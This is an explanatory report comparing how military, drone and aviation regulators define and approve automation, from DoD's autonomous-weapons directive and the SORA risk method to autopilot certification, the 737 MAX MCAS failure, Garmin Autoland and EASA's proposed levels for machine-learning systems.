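The military services had spent heavily on defining autonomy and on roadmaps for developing it one level at a time. Many of these roadmaps drew on Sheridan's scale, which the task force thought planners had misread. The scale describes how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment. Planners treated its levels as increasingly difficult stages and assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a drone may follow its route unaided while a person interprets its video, so it is at two levels at once, and the division of work may change a minute later.

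A manager aiming for the next level tends to ask what the computer must do, instead of what the computer and its operators must achieve together. According to the task force, this produces brittle systems, which work well in expected conditions but need extra people in any others. Levels also encouraged buyers to treat autonomy as a component of the vehicle. The task force wanted the services to buy the software separately so they could upgrade it without buying new vehicles.

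The task force drew its examples mainly from drones over Iraq and Afghanistan. A single combat air patrol could need 170 people to support it. Data from Predator drones required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of it reached soldiers on foot. The task force also estimated that automating take-off and landing could cut the Predator's operating costs by 30%.

These figures show how expensive it is to design a drone without considering the people around it. They are weaker evidence against autonomy levels, because the task force also blamed the poor training and extra staffing on the rush to get drones into combat.

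### The framework the Board proposed instead

The task force wanted designers of every system to list the decisions made at each echelon, from the person controlling one vehicle to the team leader and the mission commander, and to allocate each decision to a person, a computer or both. They would then check how the allocation changes between the start, middle and end of the mission. For instance, a drone might plan its own route before take-off but leave a change of target to the team leader.

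Finally, they would consider five trade-offs that more autonomy can upset:

| Trade-off | Possible gain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal performance or resilience | More precise results in familiar situations | The system copes badly with surprises |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | Less computation | The system keeps following a plan that no longer fits |
| Central or distributed control | The right echelon takes each action | Coordination becomes expensive |
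| Local or global view | Detail that suits the area of interest | Too much data slows decisions |
| Short-term or long-term goals | More trust, because risks match priorities | People and machines stop working together |

A 2015 Pentagon briefing, Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, cited the framework as a starting point. The framework helps designers ask better questions than a level does, but it is much harder to put in a contract, because two bidders could allocate the decisions quite differently and both claim to have followed it.

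The Board's criticism applies most strongly to schemes that grade a whole vehicle. NASA's questionnaire goes function by function, so it already allows for a machine that does some things alone and others with help.

### American rules for autonomous weapons

Four months after the Board's report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive concentrates on one function, choosing and attacking targets. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses everything it attacks. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the January 2023 edition of the directive, has three main categories:

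- **Semi-autonomous weapon:** once activated, it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- **Autonomous weapon:** once activated, it can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon:** a kind of autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

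An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons. It also does not apply to some operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast for a person to approve each shot, as long as those weapons target objects such as missiles and not people. Whether a weapon needs review therefore depends on its use as well as its category. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

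The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires a more rigorous review of them. In a later study, the Defense Science Board considered these the most important points for public debate, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016). The 2023 edition is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to oversee that process. Breaking Defense reported that the new edition imposed no major new limits.

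On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that people routinely confuse the categories and called for tighter definitions.

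CSIS would go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, because if one program finds targets, a second ranks them and a third assigns a drone to each, regulators can learn little from the drone's category about how much people decided.

### Approving a civil drone by its risk

Civil regulators could also avoid deciding how autonomous a drone is. In a 2019 statement quoted in *Autonomous Operations Basics*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said there was no common understanding of autonomy or its levels. It still expected operators of autonomous drones to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as for any other flight.

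The main method for doing this is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), by the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators. SORA covers operations that are too risky for the simplest drone rules but don't need the certification that crewed aircraft go through. The current version, JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), has applied in the EU since 29 September 2025, though EU Drone Port notes that member states may accept applications under the old version during a transition period.

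SORA's goal is less than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the operation. The goal does not cover privacy or damage to infrastructure.

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels over a suburb with a drone that is 2.5 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. The most densely populated part of the route has 4,000 people per square kilometre. The assessment would go roughly like this:

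1. **Initial ground risk.** A table combines the drone's size and speed with the population density. This drone gets a 6 on a scale from 1 to 10.
2. **Final ground risk.** The company gets one point off because buildings shelter most people, and another for a parachute that it has tested. The result is 4. Each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk.
3. **Air risk.** There are four classes, from a (almost no crewed aircraft) to d (the highest risk of collision). Suppose the aviation authority's map puts this airspace in class b.
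4. **Assurance level.** A second table combines the two results into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. A ground risk of 4 and an air risk of b give SAIL III.
5. **Containment.** The company considers where the drone might crash if it flew away. In three minutes at top speed it could travel 5.4 km. The lowest standard of containment is enough if that area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and there is no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 within 1 km of the flight area.
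6. **Safety objectives.** The SAIL determines how strictly the company must meet each of 17 objectives, such as crew training and maintenance. At SAIL III, one objective has a high standard, nine have a medium standard and six have a low one. The company need not demonstrate the last.

These standards cover how well a measure works and how good the evidence for it is. At the low standard, the company can usually just declare that it has met the objective. The medium standard requires supporting evidence, and the high standard requires verification by a competent third party.

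Small changes to the operation can greatly change its requirements. If the authority rejected the parachute, the ground risk would be 5 and the operation would need SAIL IV, with four objectives at the high standard and twelve at the medium. Moving the flights into Class C airspace would also raise the SAIL to IV, even with the parachute.

The SAIL table in effect assigns the level required by either ground risk or air risk, whichever is higher. Low air risk therefore cannot offset high ground risk, whereas it could in an ALFUS average.

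### Where autonomy enters the assessment

If the company then replaces manual control with software and the remote pilot only watches, the drone remains at SAIL III because its size, speed, route and airspace are the same. JARUS designed the method to apply to "all levels of automation", and none of the figures that determine the SAIL refers to who is flying.

Autonomy matters when the company has to show how it will meet the requirements. If the pilot can see the drone, JARUS accepts the pilot's eyesight as the means of avoiding other aircraft. Beyond visual line of sight, the company needs another way to detect them, decide what to do, send the command, carry it out and check the result. The required performance rises from low in class b to high in class d. Several of the 17 objectives also concern how work is divided between people and software, including the radio link, the pilot's display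 and automatic protection against human error.

In a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about drone flights beyond visual line of sight, NBAA (2023), which represents American business aviation, supported more automation where it demonstrably increased safety. But it opposed any change to the basic right-of-way rule, which requires pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. It also wanted drone companies to be able to propose their own ways of meeting performance standards.

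SORA's main advantage is that a regulator can approve a drone without settling what autonomy means. Its weakness is that it assigns the same SAIL to a well-understood autopilot and to new software that may fail in unfamiliar ways. The difference has to be addressed through the safety objectives, but at SAIL III the objective for the safety and reliability of the drone's design only has to be met to the low standard. JARUS warns against using SORA as a checklist, and an authority can demand more evidence, as it probably should for unfamiliar software.

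### Why JARUS also wrote a set of levels

JARUS has not given up on levels. Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, set out a scale for JARUS that grades each function of a drone separately. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates it with the control of flight speed:

| Level | Who does the work | Example: flight speed |
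|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual operation | The human, with no support | The pilot sets the throttle without a speed reading |
| 1: Assisted operation | The human, with information from the machine | The pilot sets the throttle using a display of the speed and its limits |
| 2: Task reduction | The human leads and the machine shares the work | The pilot chooses a speed and the machine adjusts the throttle |
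| 3: Supervised automation | The machine, while the human watches continuously | The machine chooses the speed and the pilot supervises |
| 4: Manage by exception | The machine, which alerts the human to problems | The machine chooses the speed and alerts the pilot if it passes a limit |
| 5: Full automation | The machine | Nobody expects the pilot to monitor the speed or intervene |

Each function's grade applies only within the limits stated for that function. A drone in "follow-me" mode, for example, has to recognise a person, control its flight and avoid obstacles, and it may do each at a different level. Grading each function separately answers the Defense Science Board's objection that a vehicle can be at several levels at once.

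Bloch-Hansen and colleagues find levels useful because each one implies different duties for the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator. They describe these duties at every level. If the parcel company moved collision avoidance from Level 3 to Level 4, its SAIL would stay the same, but its pilots would no longer have to watch constantly for other aircraft. They would need reliable alerts and practice at taking over suddenly. SORA determines how strong the company's evidence must be, and the automation level helps the company work out what that evidence should be about.

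A list of levels can still fail to show a person's total workload. A pilot may easily supervise one Level 3 function but be unable to supervise six at once, even though each function would have the same grade in both cases. The Board's concern about neglecting the human therefore applies to this scale too, unless someone also assesses the pilot's whole job.

### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

The Defense Science Board rejected levels because it saw autonomy as a continuum. Newman rejects them for the opposite reason, that a task is either autonomous or not. On this view, even a modern lift is autonomous if nobody supervises it. This simple rule is appealing because it avoids arguments about how clever a machine must be and makes clear when a person has no work to do.

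To test it, imagine an armed drone that selects a target, shows it to the operator and attacks after ten seconds unless the operator vetoes the attack. The operator may veto but need not approve. Compare it with a drone that waits for approval:

| Situation | Newman's definition | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator must approve each target | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| The operator can veto, and is watching | Not autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
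| The operator can veto, but is not watching | Autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised |

Newman's answer changes when the operator looks away, although the drone is the same. Newman would accept this. But Newman's definition also groups the approval drone with the watched veto drone, even though the approval drone holds its fire if the operator does nothing and the veto drone attacks. The directive separates them, which makes more sense for officials who must approve a weapon before anyone knows how attentive its operator will be.

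Supervision can also be partial. Suppose one operator oversees ten veto drones and needs ten seconds to check each proposed target. If each drone proposes one target a minute, checking them all would take 100 seconds every minute, so at least four in ten proposals would go ahead unchecked. Newman could reply that six decisions are supervised and four are autonomous, with none in between. This is consistent, but the share of decisions the operator cannot check is still a matter of degree, and a regulator would want to limit it.

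Supervision can be better or worse even for a single decision. An operator with a clear picture and a minute to think has a much more useful veto than one with a blurred image and two seconds. Both operators are supervising by Newman's definition if they are watching and willing to act. "Autonomous" may well work as a yes-or-no term for a single task, but a regulator approving a drone whose operator can veto its attacks would still have to specify how long the operator has, what the operator can see, and whether the drone attacks if the radio link fails.

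## Aircraft: authority granted and limited one function at a time

Airliner regulators set requirements for each automatic function separately and give the aircraft no overall grade. Each function has its own conditions of use, reliability requirement and way for a pilot to take over. For example, on a foggy morning, two pilots might take off by hand, then let the autopilot fly the climb and cruise and land the aircraft. Software that prevents a stall may be running throughout the flight.

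The captain could not tell from a single grade for that flight whether the aircraft may land itself at a particular airport when the visibility is 100 metres. Separate approvals are also useful when something breaks. If one of three autopilot computers fails before departure, the airline may lose permission to land in the thickest fog but keep its other permissions.

The price is length. The American guidance on autopilots alone, FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), has nearly 90 pages before its appendices, and a legislator who wanted a short answer would not find one there. (Europe's regulator has proposed levels for aircraft systems that use machine learning, but conventional autopilots have none.)

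### How bad a failure would be, and how often it may happen

The approval of a function starts from what would happen if it failed. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures into five classes and gives the highest acceptable probability for each:

| Class | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
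| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A failure's class depends on what the function is allowed to do. An autopilot that switches itself off in clear air at 35,000 feet gives the pilots a little more work. If it does so just above a runway they can't see, it could kill everyone on board. A manufacturer therefore has to show much greater reliability to get approval for automatic landing in fog than for an autopilot used only in the cruise.

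The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all such faults. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the target equally among them: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flying to accumulate a billion hours, so nobody can confirm the figure by testing. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, but it warns applicants not to rely on the number alone.

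With rare exceptions, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, so the calculations usually concern combinations of failures. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup sensor has already failed without anyone noticing, the main sensor may fail no more than about once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the two failures are independent, so manufacturers also have to look for causes that could produce both.

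Complex software has too many possible states to test them all, so the FAA expects a development process whose rigour depends on how much harm a fault could do. DO-178, the software standard it recognises, has five levels for this. Because these levels are based on consequences, a simple function that could crash the aircraft gets stricter treatment than a sophisticated one that could not.

The method is least convincing in its treatment of pilots. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If pilots can be expected to recognise a failure and handle it without being overloaded, analysts are allowed to assume that they will succeed. Suppose a fault rated major occurs once every 100,000 hours in a fleet that flies a million hours a year, so crews face it ten times a year. If one crew in 100 handled it badly enough to crash, there would be one crash every ten years,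 or every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots would make the analysis depend even more on this assumption.

### What an autopilot must let the pilot do

The current American autopilot rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, dates from 2006. FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) justified it by pointing to vulnerabilities in the existing systems. The rule and the FAA's guidance cover each stage of using an autopilot:

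- **Engagement:** a pilot should be able to switch the autopilot on with one action. A display must show which mode it is in, because the position of a switch is not a good enough indication.
- **Control:** the autopilot may not put hazardous loads on the aircraft or take it dangerously off its path, even when it malfunctions. The rule assumes that the pilot starts to correct a malfunction within a reasonable time.
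- **Disconnection:** each pilot has a button on the control wheel and should be able to find it without looking. A light and a distinctive sound then warn both pilots that nobody but them is flying.
- **Override:** a pilot can also push against the autopilot without disconnecting it first. It should disconnect under a significant force, which on some aircraft is 25 pounds (about 11 kg). If a lighter push leaves it engaged, it may not respond in a way that creates a hazard, such as steadily trimming the aircraft against the pilot.

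An autopilot's limited authority can be dangerous. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, and the autopilot held the wings nearly level until it had little control left to apply. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The FAA now advises manufacturers to provide a warning before pilots take over an aircraft in such a state, a principle it calls "bark before bite".

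A broader rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, covers everything the pilots use from their seats. Equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* has almost the same wording. According to FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the rule is meant to prevent errors caused by poor design and to help crews manage the errors they still make. The duty to help crews manage errors does not cover errors of skill in flying by hand.

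### Landing in fog

Permission to land in poor visibility depends on two measurements. The runway visual range is how far a pilot can see along the runway. The decision height is the point at which the pilot must either have seen enough to land or abandon the approach. The traditional international categories are:

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | At least 200 feet | At least 550 metres |
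| II | 100 to 200 feet | At least 300 metres |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | At least 175 metres |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | 50 to 175 metres |
| IIIC | None | No minimum |

Pilots can land by hand in Category I, but by Category III they have almost no time to do so. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second on a normal three-degree path descends at about 3.7 metres per second, so it takes about 17 seconds to reach the ground from 200 feet and about 4 seconds from 50 feet. With a visual range of 50 metres, the pilots see less than one second ahead.

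How low the equipment may fly the aircraft therefore depends on what it does after a fault. A fail-passive system disconnects without disturbing the flight path much, and the pilot must land or climb away. Two computers that check each other are enough for this, because a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, though not which one. A fail-operational system can lose a computer and still complete the landing, for instance by having three computers and disregarding one that disagrees with the other two.

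Some aircraft show the pilots whether the automatic landing system is currently fail-passive or fail-operational. The FAA's guidance mentions the labels "Land 2" and "Land 3", which have those respective meanings on several Boeing models. Suppose an aircraft is approaching in thick fog with Land 3 showing. If one computer fails at 600 feet, the display changes to Land 2, and the crew must abandon the approach unless the visibility is good enough for a fail-passive landing. If the same computer fails at 60 feet, the landing continues. Below the alert height, often 100 or 200 feet, landing with the remaining computers is safer than climbing away.

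Before an approved aircraft can land itself, the airline needs authorisation, the crew needs training, and the airport has to keep vehicles and other aircraft away from the radio beams that guide the landing. The same aircraft may therefore be allowed to land itself at one airport but not at another.

### Should a pilot be able to exceed the limits?

Certification also lets manufacturers differ on whether the pilot or the computers have final authority. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, starting with the A320 in 1988, have hard limits. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking it beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but the pilot can still turn it further.

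Airbus reasons that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be able to pull the stick all the way back at once and get the steepest climb the aircraft can safely manage. Without a hard limit, the pilot has to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall and may pull too little or too much. Boeing reasons that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the person responsible for the aircraft should be free to overstress it if the alternative is a crash.

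The 747 that fell over the Pacific supports Boeing's side but does not settle the argument. Its crew pulled about 5 g in the recovery, twice the hard limit on an Airbus, and landed the damaged aircraft with everyone alive. But hard limits might have prevented the dive.

Hard limits also depend on accurate sensor data. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at the same angle after take-off from Bilbao. Because the two faults had a common cause, voting among the sensors failed. The flight-control computers accepted the two readings that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. The pilots eventually disabled the protection by switching off some of the computers that supplied the false data.

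An airliner with hard limits and one with soft limits would probably get the same grade on any scale of autonomy if they had the same crew and autopilot, even though the difference could be decisive for a pilot in an emergency.

### Air France 447: the automation withdraws

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the hard limit that prevents a stall. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

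The automation disconnected, as designed, because it could not fly safely on false airspeeds. The readings recovered within about a minute, but the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. The stall warning made it harder to recognise, because the warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, and resumed when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

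The assumption that pilots could cope with losing their airspeed readings was too optimistic for a crew with little training in flying by hand at high altitude, although other crews had kept control in similar conditions. The normal flight controls would have prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft by pulling back on the stick, but they lost that protection when they most needed it. A rule that limits the jolt when an autopilot disconnects does little to help a crew that is confused about what the aircraft is doing.

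### The 737 MAX: authority grows, scrutiny does not

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was software that lowered the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. The first design activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser up to 0.6 degrees.

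Boeing then extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed a second trigger, based on g-force, so a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate the system. The limit applied to each activation separately, and if the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

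Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. That rating allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor, which a catastrophic rating would have ruled out. Pilots also had less help than Boeing assumed. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed that feature, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Pilots could still use two switches to cut off power to the stabiliser's motor.

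Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on flights in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide until Boeing had redesigned the system (OPB, 2025). The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that some of the FAA's key certification engineers had not known about the increase in MCAS's authority, although its flight-test staff had.

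The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each steep-angle event, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column alone. The FAA approved these changes in November 2020. Its 2024 guidance on safety assessment follows Congress's instruction to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. The accompanying FAA rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardised the criteria for assessing systems, including flight controls.

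MCAS is serious evidence against function-by-function approval, because regulators had a method for catching this kind of fault and it did not work. A grade for the whole aircraft would not have caught the fault either, since the MAX had the same crew and the same autopilot before and after the change to MCAS. A rule that reopens a function's safety analysis whenever the function gains authority would have been more likely to catch it.

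### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Overriding a pilot's inputs can also save lives. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

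The system is for pilots who have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented, or concentrated on a target for too long. In the last two cases, the pilot may be steering towards the ground, sure that nothing is wrong, so a system that waited for consent would be useless. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at more than 8 g. The student's jet dived while the instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover, and the system pulled the F-16 out of the dive.

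By early 2019, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. The count has risen since. These data are unusually good for a safety function because investigators can reconstruct each dive and judge whether the pilot would have recovered without the system.

Like MCAS, this system moves the controls without the pilot's approval. But its designers ranked avoiding harm first, not impeding the pilot second and preventing collisions third. It acts only when an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. A mistaken activation also does much less damage than MCAS's repeated movements towards the ground, because the manoeuvre pulls the aircraft away from the ground, lasts only a few seconds and can be cancelled by the pilot.

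### An autopilot for when nobody can fly

Garmin's Autoland does more than any other function described here, but only in an emergency. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for too long or the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, announces by radio what it will do, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot can switch it off at any time, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

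Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a twin-engine King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's account in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* explains that after a loss of pressure, the system first brings the aircraft down to 15,000 feet and begins the landing sequence only if the pilots do not intervene.

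Both pilots were conscious and could have taken over. They faced cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure, and decided to leave the system on while they watched it. The operator gave as one reason the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, which did not let the pilots keep the functions they wanted, such as navigation, and do the rest themselves.

Meanwhile, the system was falsely broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" to air traffic control. The designers had allowed for a pilot who was unable to fly, but the message did not cover a pilot who chose to leave the system in control. The airport closed to other traffic, and a controller cleared the aircraft to land on any runway without knowing whether anyone could hear. It landed safely near Denver.

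*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports that Garmin called the flight the "first use of Autoland from start-to-finish in an actual emergency". The FAA said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board said it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. Sweeney and Ali also report that, according to limits Garmin publishes, the system does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, has run out of fuel or has controls that can't move freely.

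The FAA approves Autoland separately for each aircraft model. On 30 September 2026, it approved the system for the Epic E1000 AX, a single-engine turboprop, which also activated it on aircraft that customers already had (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland For Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*). Two weeks later, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). The King Air's landing was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency, so the evidence for trusting the system comes almost entirely from its tests and safety analysis.

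## Aircraft with machine learning: the levels proposed by Europe's regulator

EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, has spent several years developing levels for systems that use machine learning. Each level applies to one such system and the task it shares with a person, so the aircraft as a whole has no grade. The levels help EASA decide what evidence a manufacturer should provide, because the usual ways of checking aircraft software don't work well on learned behaviour.

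### Why the usual software checks fall short

Under DO-178C, the current version of the software standard for airliners, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they can write code from them. An inspector should be able to pick any piece of code and find the requirement it implements, or start from a requirement and find the code and its tests.

This does not work for a neural network. Suppose a company wants software that finds the runway in a camera image. It can specify how accurate the software must be, but nobody writes the rules for recognising a runway. Training adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the network's answers match labelled examples, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather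 than deterministic".

The neural networks EASA is prepared to consider stop learning before approval, and a frozen network normally gives the same answer to the same image. For these networks, the same paper overstates the problem when it argues that a neural network fails the standard's assumption that the same input always produces the same output. The difficulty is that nobody can tell from a network's requirements what it will do with an untested image.

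In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. The company has to show that its data are correct and represent the conditions of use, and that the network performs well on data it was not trained on. The company must also define an operational envelope for the system, which EASA calls the operational domain, and a more detailed one for the learned part. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft, the agency treats these limits as a "proxy" for traceability. The limits are weaker evidence than a trace to a requirement, because the network can still give a wrong answer within them.

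*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing those conditions into small boxes and checking the data in each. This is hard because the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of conditions. If the runway software's limits involve five conditions, such as distance, height and visibility, and each has ten bands, there are 100,000 boxes. Three more conditions would make it 100 million. Even if the network made no errors in a test on 10,000 independent images, the company could be 95% confident only that its error rate on similar images was below about 3 in 10,000.

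### The levels and the boundaries between them

The 2024 paper defined six levels but gave guidance only for the lower four. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next version, Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to advanced automation and adds a Level 0. The table combines the draft's structure with the boundary tests from the 2024 paper.

| Level | What the system does | What sets it apart from the level above it in this table | Example |
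|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Low automation | Gathers and analyses information in the background | – | Software that processes sensor data and has no direct user |
| 1A: Human augmentation | Improves the information a person receives | A person interacts with it directly | Weather radar enhanced by machine learning |
| 1B: Human assistance | Helps a person choose what to do | It supports a decision | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
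| 2A: Cooperation | Decides or acts under a person's direction | It can carry out actions itself | A system that continues with an automatic landing unless the pilot chooses to go around |
| 2B: Collaboration | Works towards a shared goal and can take on different tasks as the situation changes | It has some authority to decide | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: Safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, and alerts a person to problems | The person can override it only when safety or security requires it | A drone in a fleet whose operator ends its flight after an alert |
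| 3B: Non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | Nobody is involved in the operation | A delivery drone that nobody monitors or can recall |

(The 3B example is hypothetical. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone blog's guide to the proposed rules, supplies the weather radar.)

EASA classifies a system by the highest level it can reach at full capability, much as Lee and colleagues grade surgical robots. The level does not change during a flight. A system that nearly always just makes suggestions would still be at Level 2A if it could also carry one out. EASA also tells applicants not to divide a system into very small functions, because a minor function that nobody is meant to supervise could give the whole system too high a level. Applicants who are in doubt should choose the higher level.

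The line between Levels 1B and 2A is not entirely clear. EASA's overview says that the person carries out all the actions at Level 1, but a later note allows automatic actions at that level and says they don't affect the classification. Yet EASA places an assistant that automatically configures the aircraft for landing at Level 2A, even if the pilot made the decision. Two companies with the same assistant could therefore cite EASA's text to justify different levels.

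### What changes with the level, and what changes with the danger

Applicants must assess safety, security and ethics in full at every level. The level mostly affects what they must show about the people using the system. At Level 1B, for example, pilots need to understand a suggestion well enough to accept or reject it. At Level 2A, pilots must be able to cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.

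Level 2B adds requirements for communication and a shared picture of the situation. In one of EASA's examples, the system manages an aircraft's speed during a descent while the pilot controls its attitude and trim. Designers fix such divisions of work in advance at Level 2A, but the pilot and the system can change them in flight at Level 2B. If either the pilot or the system could perform any of six tasks, the company would need to test up to 64 ways to divide the work, as well as the handovers between them. EASA's slides on *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* add a duty to ensure that no Level 2 system manipulates its users or creates attachment.

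At Level 3, a person can no longer oversee everything. The 2026 draft offers two alternatives, according to mefby. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. The company would then have to show that the overseeing system also works and doesn't fail in the same situations as the one it oversees.

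As with other aircraft software, a learned component has a separate assurance level based on how severe its failure would be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). EASA said in 2024 that it would not initially accept components at levels A or B if they used supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. It would accept components that used unsupervised learning, which has no labels, only at D or E.

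Imagine that the runway software outlines the runway on the pilots' display, and that the company later wants to do more with it. The severities here are illustrative, since a real company would have to justify them with a safety assessment:

| Use | AI level | Effect of showing the runway in the wrong place | Assurance level | Within EASA's 2024 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines the runway on a clear day, when the pilots can see it | 1A | Minor | D | Yes |
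| Advises whether to continue in haze, with other guidance available | 1B | Major | C | Yes |
| Steers the approach in clear weather, down to a height where the pilots can still correct it | 2A | Major | C | Yes |
| Outlines the runway in fog, as the pilots' only guidance to the ground | 1A | Catastrophic | A | No |

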